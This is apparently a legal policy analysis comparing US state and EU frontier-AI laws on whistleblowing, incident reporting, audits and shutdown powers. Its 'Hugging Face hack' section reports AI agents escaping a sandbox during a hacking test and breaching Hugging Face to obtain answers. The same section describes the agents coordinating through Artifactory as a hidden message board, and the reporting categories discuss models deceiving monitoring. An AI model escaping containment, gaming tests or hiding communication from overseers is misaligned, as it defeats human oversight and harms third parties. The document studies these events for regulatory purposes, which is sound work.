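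The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* lists this among the key remaining differences from SB 53. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reports that an early 2025 draft did have one, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes such protections as part of the original law that Hochul signed. But it also says that law required an annual audit, which isn't in the June 2025 text, so it may be describing the earlier draft.

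The omission matters less than it might because New York's general whistleblower law is broad. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. They must usually try to tell the employer first. The engineer in the example would probably be safer in New York than in California. However, Section 740 doesn't give AI workers an anonymous internal channel and is of doubtful use to the many who work in California.

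In September 2026 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The alert named no company or investigation. Clark (2026), in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, calls this "actively soliciting" complaints. In November James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026), so the tips will probably reach people who know the law. The portal gives workers a way to report, but it adds no legal protection if their employer identifies them.

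### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU requires companies to send the regulator much fuller documents but guarantees the public less. Under Measure 1.4 of the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, a signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. The signatory also submits a Model Report for each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how it assessed and reduced risk, and how it intends the model to behave. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires.

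Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company selling the same model in California and the EU could therefore have to publish a report for Californians that it doesn't have to publish for Europeans, while the AI Office reads passages that no Californian official has a stated right to see.

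Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. Article 87 extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, whether or not they work on safety. But like California's section 1102.5, it mainly protects people who report breaches of law. Because the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, an engineer in Europe who reports a serious unaddressed danger will more often be reporting a breach than one in California.

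## What must be reported, and how fast

Each bill's reporting deadline applies only to events that meet its definition of an incident. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had three days to tell California's attorney general that someone had stolen its model's weights. Under SB 53, the developer must report the theft only if it injures someone or leads to a catastrophe.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
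|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of covered models | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Harm required | No | No | For three of four categories | For three of four categories |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | On learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief | Same | On discovery | On a determination, or on learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
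| Recipient | Attorney general | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate rule | No separate rule | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

### What counts as an incident

Section 22602(c) of SB 1047, in the California Legislature's enrolled text, covers any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

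- The model acts autonomously, and not because a user asked it to.
- Someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls critically fail.
- Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

None of these requires a victim, but the word "demonstrably" excludes trivial events. For example, a chatbot that books a restaurant without being asked has acted on its own, but it hasn't made mass casualties more likely.

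The RAISE Act as passed has a similar list in § 1420(13), and adds any known case of critical harm. The listed events must provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" (New York State Senate), which is a slightly different test from SB 1047's. If a model breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it within a minute, the breakout may not have made a disaster any likelier, so SB 1047 arguably doesn't cover it. But the breakout is evidence that the risk was higher than the engineers had thought, which is enough under the New York wording.

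SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident (section 22757.11(d), in the text on GovBuddy):

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

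The amended RAISE Act repeats these categories in § 1420(4).

The harm requirements produce some odd results. Any injury, even a broken finger, is enough for the first category, but property damage doesn't count. If thieves used a stolen model to destroy $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it. The second category, on its natural reading, requires an actual catastrophe above the law's casualty or damage threshold, which Cal OES would probably already know about.

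Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The statute's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Section 1107(c) of the Labor Code also counts access to weights that leads to property damage or loss, and it covers all foundation models. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, so an employee's job could include handling a "critical safety incident" that the company doesn't have to report.

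Only the deception category applies when no one has been harmed, and it is narrow. If a model hides its actions from monitoring software during ordinary use, the developer must still decide whether this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that considers the behaviour an isolated bug may decide it has nothing to report, and Cal OES would probably never learn of that decision.

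### When the clock starts

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the statute doesn't define that word. A company could argue that it hasn't discovered a theft until its investigators are sure it happened.

New York's final text leaves less room for delay. Under *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company's lawyers could postpone a determination for weeks, but the company has much less control over when it learns such facts.

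The second starting point, the reasonable-belief test, was missing from the terms Hochul announced when she signed the original bill. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her as describing a report within 72 hours of the company's determination. The final text restored the test, which SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed had also used. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief test almost useless, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect.

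Both later laws also have an emergency rule, which a California Assembly committee added when amending SB 53. Once a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This disclosure doesn't appear to replace the ordinary report to Cal OES or DIGIT.

The emergency rule has a serious gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves announce that they will use stolen weights to attack a water plant tomorrow. Nobody is hurt yet, so the theft is not a critical safety incident, and neither law requires the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway. The rule also requires disclosure to the authority "as required by law", which a developer could read as limiting the duty to cases where another law already demands disclosure.

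### The EU's four deadlines

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Measure 9.3 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a deadline for the initial report according to what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
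| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only suspects this with reasonable likelihood. A company probably has longer to report a death than a break-in because a break-in can spread while officials wait, and because it takes time to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

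The five-day deadline may be open to challenge. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, infrastructure failure and serious harm to property, and doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary says the Act's definitions take priority if the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that a theft of model weights with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that the Code lists the removal of weights by an unauthorised person, and that the theft is itself serious harm to property.

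### A theft, hour by hour

In this example, a company develops a frontier model in California and New York, sells it in the EU and has signed the Code. Its tests show that the model is very good at hacking. The comparison assumes that all four state texts are in force.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), thieves copy the weights. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March (day 2), an engineer finds records of a huge transfer to an unknown server, and the security team suspects a theft. At 9 a.m. on Sunday 7 March (day 6), the team confirms it. Nobody is hurt.

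The transfer records probably support a reasonable belief, so the 72 hours under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed end at 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March, a day before the company is certain. If the company had had only a hunch, the 72 hours would have started with the confirmation and ended at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March. The Code's five days end on Monday 8 March if they start with the transfer records, and on Friday 12 March if they start with the confirmation. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the reporting period never starts.

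Suppose the thieves also use the model to attack a factory's control system on Saturday 6 March, and a machine badly burns a worker. The company learns this at 9 a.m. on Sunday, as it confirms the theft.

| Text | Nobody hurt | Worker injured |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California's attorney general by 9 a.m., 6 March | Same, with a second report by 9 a.m., 10 March if the attack is a separate incident |
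| RAISE Act as passed | New York's attorney general and homeland security division by 9 a.m., 6 March | Same, with a possible second report by 9 a.m., 10 March |
| SB 53 | No report | Cal OES by 22 March |
| RAISE Act as amended | No report | DIGIT by 9 a.m., 10 March |
| EU Code | AI Office by 8 March | AI Office by 8 March about the theft and by 22 March about the injury |

If the thieves are still inside other factories and more workers are in imminent danger, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March.

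The company could try to avoid the later laws by arguing that the attack, not the theft, caused the injury. That argument would leave the first category nearly empty, because stolen weights can't hurt anyone until somebody uses them. A more practical problem is that the company may never hear about the factory, or may not know that the attackers used its model, since the thieves have no reason to tell it.

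### Whether short deadlines produce useful reports

Three days after discovering a break-in, a company often doesn't know how the attackers got in or whether they have left. A report at that stage will contain mistakes, and it has to be written by the same people who are trying to stop the attack. Some reports will be false alarms. In the example, the 6 March report would have gone out before anyone had confirmed a theft.

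But a warning can be useful before it is complete. An official who hears about the theft on 6 March can alert other laboratories that the same group may attack them, and police can ask a hosting company to preserve the server. By 22 March the thieves could have copied the weights many times and wiped the machine. The state forms are also short enough for a company to complete in an afternoon. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether internal use of the model was involved.

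The larger weakness of both later laws is that a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to. A developer could send New York four sentences on day 3 and nothing else. California's longer deadline gives a company time to investigate, but its reporting form has no question about what caused the incident.

The EU Code handles this better. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose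 AI models* (2025).

The Code's recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, add that companies should start keeping track before they notice an incident, because the relevant records may be lost or overwritten by then. The recitals also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither later state law has a similar statement. Cal OES and DIGIT can pass the otherwise confidential reports they receive to the attorney general, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them brief.

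### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not require reports of near misses, except those that fall under the deception category.

There is a case for requiring reports only when harm has occurred. Developers run enormous numbers of tests and often see strange behaviour, so a broader duty could overwhelm a small office with reports of insignificant events. An injury is also easier to recognise than an increase in risk. Under SB 1047, the developer would have been the first to judge whether an event "demonstrably" made critical harm more likely, and would have had an interest in deciding that the event didn't.

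But catastrophes are rare, so regulators must learn mostly from near misses. If one escape in 50 injures somebody, and the law requires reports only of escapes that cause injury, an average of 49 escapes will go unreported before the first report arrives. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries for similar lessons, but it leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model.

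The harm requirement also fits badly with SB 53's stated purpose. Section 1(m) describes incident reports as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help them respond when dangerous capabilities appear, but a risk that has already injured someone is no longer just emerging. Ziosi expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about the serious ones.

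The EU doesn't require separate reports on near misses either. Signatories include data on them only when they appear connected to a serious incident. But the Code lists cyberattacks and stolen weights without requiring an injury, so it covers many of the events the state laws miss. A state could do the same by naming a few events that are easy to recognise, such as the theft of weights or a model's escape onto the internet. The company then wouldn't have to judge how much the risk had increased, and the office wouldn't receive a report on every odd test result.

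### The Hugging Face hack as a test

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much depends on the definition. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the agents used an unknown flaw during a hacking test to get out of their sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production systems (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

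Pho reports that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is clearly right for three of the four categories, since no death, injury or catastrophic damage has been reported and loss of control alone does not meet the threshold.

The deception category is less clear-cut. The agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into a message board, and Fortune (2026) reports that they worked together through such boards without human involvement. If they did this to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, it might count as a deceptive technique. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive, and the behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion seems the better reading, but others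 are possible.

The amended RAISE Act has the same categories, so it would have led to the same result despite its shorter deadline.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. The agents acted on their own, a technical control failed, and the attorney general could have argued that hacking agents with their safeguards off were more dangerous on the internet than in a sandbox. The RAISE Act as passed fits the facts even better, because the escape was evidence of a higher risk even if it didn't create one. However, both New York texts apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack and covers a model's whole life cycle, so it probably required a report, although a provider could question whether the duty covers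 a model it never placed on the EU market.

OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier warnings. In May, agents used Artifactory to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it, causing an outage. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither warning was reportable under SB 53. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the July outage might have been reportable as a critical failure of controls, if the Act had covered the model. Officials could then have asked questions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

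OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar escapes. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, after alarm over such incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). His order can't change SB 53's definition of an incident, which is in the statute.

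### Reports to California so far

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, and no developer is publicly known to have filed one. The office's first annual summary, due from 2027, won't publicly identify the models involved, as Johnson (2025) notes. Even a total of zero reports would be little evidence about safety in 2026, because the count would exclude the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

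## Independent audits and why the later laws dropped them

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such requirement, although earlier drafts of both included one. Several published accounts attribute an audit requirement to the wrong version of the RAISE Act, and that mistake reached California's legislators while they were writing SB 53.

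"Audit" can mean two kinds of work. A compliance auditor compares what a company did with a set of rules, mostly by reading records and questioning staff. A technical evaluator tests the model itself, for example by trying to make it help with a biological weapon. Suppose a company gives each new model a 300-question quiz and releases it with a basic filter if it scores below 60%. A compliance auditor would check that the company gave the quiz, recorded the score correctly and installed the filter. A technical evaluator would look for dangerous abilities that the quiz missed.

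### SB 1047's annual audit

Under section 22603(e) of the bill that the California Legislature passed, every developer of a covered model had to retain a third-party auditor each year from 1 January 2026. The auditor had a right to see whatever unredacted material the work required, and had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any violations the auditor had found, with recommendations for improvement
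- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full text on request.

The audit covered everything in section 22603, including the duties of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In the quiz example, an auditor would therefore have had to confirm that the company followed its own protocol and also decide whether 300 multiple-choice questions amounted to reasonable care. That second task is close to an evaluator's job, and it would have required people who understood biological weapons as well as corporate records.

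SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by the new Board of Frontier Models. The rules had to protect the integrity and independence of the auditing process and be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But developers had to retain their first auditors during 2026, possibly before the rules existed. Until the rules were issued, auditors would have had only the bill's instruction to follow "best practices for auditors". The bill also didn't define independence, so it didn't expressly stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer or selling it other services.

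Section 22606(a)(3) set civil penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important or who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules. The limits appear to have been $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

The penalty clause was carelessly drafted. It cites paragraph (6), on publishing the report, where it must mean paragraph (7), on misrepresentation. This error would have mattered little, because the clause also covers intentional violations of the other paragraphs. A second error could have caused more trouble, because the $50,000 limit, read literally, applies only to a first violation of section 22604, the rule for computing clusters. An auditor and the state could therefore have disagreed about the maximum penalty for an auditor's first offence.

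An earlier plan for SB 1047 would have started audits later but given auditors more power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, proposed that from 2028 a developer would need a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model. Only a state-accredited auditor could have issued the certificate, so an auditor could have delayed a release by refusing to sign. The enrolled bill would have required audits from 2026 but dropped both the certificate and the accreditation, so a developer could have released a model months before its audit.

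### When the audit clauses came and went

| Text | Date | Audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, committee proposal | June 2024 | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 |
| SB 1047, enrolled | September 2024 | Annual audit from 2026 |
| RAISE Act as introduced (S6953) | 27 March 2025 | Annual audit from the law's effective date |
| RAISE Act, first revision (S6953-A) | 3 June 2025 | Apparently an annual audit |
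| RAISE Act as passed (S6953-B) | 9 June 2025 | None |
| SB 53, July print | 8 July 2025 | None |
| SB 53, committee amendments | 16 July 2025 | Annual audit from 2030 |
| SB 53, September text | 5 September 2025 | None |
| RAISE Act as amended (S8828) | 27 March 2026 | None |

The RAISE Act began with an audit clause copied almost word for word from SB 1047. In the March 2025 text from the New York State Senate, § 1421(4) required an annual compliance audit, with a report containing the same four parts as SB 1047's. It didn't provide for state audit rules or separate penalties for auditors. In the Senate's text of the bill as passed, § 1421(4) covers safety incident reporting, and no other section requires an audit.

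The audit clause probably disappeared in the week before the final version. Open States, which tracks state legislation, dates the first revision to 3 June and the second, final one to 9 June. An Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 from July 2025 describes a RAISE Act with annual audits, fines of $10 million and $30 million, and a $10,000 penalty for violating its whistleblower rules. This description must come from the 3 June revision, because the March text set the main fines as a percentage of compute costs and the text that passed has no whistleblower rules. The committee also linked to the 3 June revision.

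The same mistake appears in secondary sources. For example, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that passed.

The mistake influenced SB 53, which had no audit clause in early July. The committee called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two states' bills, and cited New York's passage of the RAISE Act as a sign of their importance. California then added an audit duty, partly to match one that New York had dropped five weeks earlier. The committee also had other reasons, chiefly the report from Newsom's expert group, which recommended third-party assessment.

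The audit clause the committee added, section 22757.16, was narrower than the one in SB 1047. From 2030, an independent auditor would have reported each year on whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol, and on any passages too unclear for the auditor to judge compliance. The auditor would have needed access to at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary within 30 days, while the public would have received only anonymised information in a yearly report. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

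This version lasted less than two months. A Senate floor analysis dated 12 September 2025 summarises the text of 5 September and lists no audit among the bill's duties. It doesn't explain the removal.

On outside review, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act keep only the requirements that developers describe their use of third parties in the framework and disclose in transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved.

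The July version of SB 53 would have made this disclosure much more useful. It would have required developers to report how long outside assessors had access before release, how extensive that access was, whether the assessors were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and officials. Under the enacted wording, a company might report that an outside firm tested its model for cyber risk without disclosing that the firm had two days and signed an agreement not to discuss the results.

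### The reasons for dropping audits

The best-documented objection is that the field wasn't ready. When Newsom's experts asked for comments on their draft report in March 2025, respondents said that the industry was immature, evaluation standards were lacking, and evaluators had difficulty getting access to models. The Assembly committee quoted these concerns and chose 2030 because it accepted that the market needed time.

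The lack of standards is a serious problem for technical evaluation. Two competent teams can test the same model for biological risk and reach different conclusions, because nobody has settled how much help from a model is too much. SB 1047's audit would have had the same problem, since the auditor had to judge reasonable care. But the objection is weak against the audit clause in SB 53, which used the company's own protocol as the standard. If the protocol promises a month of trials with biologists, an auditor needs no new measurement science to find out whether the trials took place.

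The shortage of auditors also looks manageable if Brookings is right that SB 53 applies to only five to eight companies, because a few competent teams could audit all of them. But having so few clients would give auditors a strong reason to be lenient. If four firms shared eight clients equally, each would have two, and a firm that angered one of them could lose half its income from this work.

Opponents also objected to the burden of audits. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* argues that the RAISE Act's audits and testing rules would cause friction and delay, and would keep out "upstart" developers. The letter cites § 1421(4), so it addressed a version that still had the audit clause. Audits would have required money and staff time. The claim about delay is less convincing, because the March bill required a yearly audit but didn't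 require one before each release. The claim about upstarts is weaker still, since the requirement applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models.

Audits also create a risk of leaks, because an auditor who reads unredacted safety plans learns where a company's defences are weak and becomes another target for thieves. California's legislators recognised in section 8 of SB 1047 that unredacted audit reports might contain company secrets or information that could threaten public safety. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a related argument against SB 53, but about published transparency reports rather than audits. Confidentiality rules and good security can reduce the risk from auditors, and a company takes a similar risk whenever it hires an outside security firm.

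New York legislators dropped the audit clause from the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before they agreed on the rewrite with Governor Hochul, so her later demands can't have been the direct cause. Legislators may have expected her to object, or may have needed votes, but either explanation is a guess.

The theory is more plausible for California. Newsom had vetoed a bill with an audit duty, and Wiener needed his signature on the next one. But Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were about how it chose which models to regulate, and his own experts favoured outside assessment. Removing the audit didn't end industry opposition either. The Senate analysis still listed eight business groups against the bill on 9 September, four days after the new text appeared. Audits may well have been a bargaining chip, but the legislative analyses don't show who asked to remove them.

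### The case for checking

The committee compared a law without audits to a teacher who lets students grade their own exams. Its main historical example, taken from the experts' report, was energy companies whose internal documents predicted harm from their products. The experts argued that stronger outside assessment could have given policymakers reliable evidence earlier. The committee also thought the state should help create an auditing industry if the market didn't produce one. That is a reasonable answer to the shortage of auditors, since few firms will train staff to do audits that no law requires.

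The experts wrote that thousands of people outside the companies are willing to look for risks, and that their varied backgrounds help them find problems that developers miss. This is a good case for giving many researchers access to a model, but a weak one for hiring one firm to read compliance records. The experts' argument for independence does apply to audits, because an employee who reports that the company broke its promises may damage their own career.

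The September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers shows what a compliance audit could add. An auditor with access to the files could have established whether the company had skipped the assessments or just hadn't published them. The July version of SB 53 would also have required the auditor to report any confusion about how OpenAI's two safety documents fit together, if that confusion made compliance impossible to determine.

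An audit wouldn't help if the auditor missed the problem or the company hid it. Financial auditors have approved the accounts of companies that later collapsed in fraud, even though financial auditing has far more settled standards than AI auditing. But an audit makes a skipped test harder to hide, because someone would have to withhold or falsify records, while under SB 53 a company can hide it by not mentioning it in a summary.

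### Illinois and the new proposal in New York

Illinois brought audits back with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The rest of the law largely follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

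Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and get it audited start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. That is still two years earlier than the start date for audits that California considered and dropped.

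Latham & Watkins calls the new Illinois duty a compliance audit, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise describes auditors who assess whether companies comply. On that description, the auditor need not test the model, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the duty "safety audits of frontier AI models", which sounds like technical testing. If a developer uses one framework in all three states, the Illinois auditor will be checking promises that California and New York can also enforce.

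In New York, Senator Gounardes tried to restore outside checks two months after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced on 15 May, would require an annual report from a "third party verifier" on whether a large frontier developer had followed its framework and where the framework needed more detail. The verifier would also check whether the company's redactions were legal and whether its statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. Officials now have no routine way to check redactions, which is one of the largest gaps in both states' disclosure rules, and the bill would close it in New York.

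The bill deals with independence in more detail than SB 1047 did. A developer couldn't make a verifier's payment depend on the result. Until 2029 it could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other, and from 2029 it could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT. DIGIT could stop a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, so a company couldn't withhold a bad one. The bill doesn't itself prevent a company from replacing a strict verifier after a year, though DIGIT could probably make a rule about that.

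The bill tracker Smith Moses shows no progress beyond its referral to a Senate committee.

### The White House commitments

Six companies have also agreed voluntarily to hire outside auditors. According to a White House announcement on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will do so and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline implements commitments the companies made in September.

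This is a year earlier than Illinois requires, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. SB 1047 had the same problem in its first year.

The focus on internal controls suggests that these auditors will look at who can stop a release, whether safety staff report to someone with authority, and whether the company follows its procedures. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe this governance, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that it works. The commitments could fill that gap if the standards are demanding and the auditors have enough access. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment doesn't face the fines in the Illinois law, and the commitments alone don't give any state official the right to read the audit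 results.

### External evaluators under the EU Code

Under the EU Code of Practice, by contrast, a signatory must have independent evaluators assess the model's systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests (safety chapter, Appendix 3.5). The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience in testing models, and the signatory must give them adequate access, information and time.

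A company can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, though it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a practical answer to the shortage of evaluators that worried Californians, because the duty applies now and a company that can't meet it has to show that it tried. The weakness is that a company could set its requirements so high, or offer such poor terms, that no suitable evaluator applies.

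The company must include any available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, or explain why it used no such evaluators. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. SB 53 requires nothing comparable. The Code doesn't require a general yearly audit of whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and leaves checking this mainly to the AI Office.

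### What each check would find

The two kinds of check catch different failures. Suppose one company has the weak plan with the 300-question quiz and follows it exactly, while another promises a month of trials with biologists and secretly skips them. Both companies' models can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

| Arrangement | Weak plan, followed | Strong plan, broken |
|---|---|---|
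| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | No required outside check | No required outside check |
| SB 1047 | Auditor probably reports inadequate testing | Auditor reports the skipped trials |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor probably finds no violation | Auditor reports the skipped trials |
| New York's S. 10373 | Verifier probably finds no violation | Verifier reports the skipped trials and any false statements about them |
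| White House commitments | Depends on the standards due in January | Probably reported as a failure of internal controls |
| EU Code | Evaluator probably finds the dangerous ability | Evaluator probably finds the dangerous ability, but may not learn about the skipped trials |

The results depend on the auditors and evaluators being competent and getting the access they need. Even then, an Illinois auditor could truthfully report that the first company had done everything it promised, even though its model was still as dangerous as the second company's.

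## Shutdown requirements and the power to stop a model

Of the four state texts, only SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The popular term for such a requirement, "kill switch", conflates three questions: whether the developer has the technical means to stop the model, when it must use them, and whether officials can force it to. These questions are separate because a developer could have the means to stop a model without any duty to use them.

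| Text | Must the developer be able to stop the model? | When must it stop the model? | Can officials force it to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, including during training | When its protocol says so, or when further use poses an unreasonable risk | Through a court injunction |
| RAISE Act as passed | Not expressly | When further deployment would create an unreasonable risk | Through a court injunction |
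| SB 53 | No | Only if its framework says so | No express power |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | Only if its framework says so | No express power based on danger |
| EU AI Act | Not expressly | When it can't otherwise reduce a systemic risk enough | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

### What a full shutdown would have stopped

Section 22602(k) of SB 1047's enrolled text defines a full shutdown as ending a covered model's training and stopping the operation of the model and all its derivatives that the developer controls. Unmodified copies count as derivatives, so the developer would have needed a way to stop every copy it was running for customers or its own staff.

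The developer had to have this capability before initial training began (section 22603(a)(2)). This timing makes sense because a model can become dangerous during training, before anyone has tested it. A training run is also easier to stop than a released model, because the developer runs it on machines it has reserved. A released model may be running as thousands of copies in several data centres, some of them belonging to cloud companies that resell access.

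An AI agent gets its instructions from a model on the developer's chips, but it may have broken into other people's computers and installed programs there. Shutting down the model stops the instructions but leaves those programs running. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covers only the model and its derivatives, so a developer could have completed one while other people still had to remove the programs from their computers.

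When shutting down a model, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a grid operator used the model to forecast electricity demand, for example, the developer could have cut off its other customers first and given the grid operator an hour to switch to another system. But the bill didn't explain how to weigh a possible blackout against the danger from the model, and left that judgement to the developer.

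### Downloadable models

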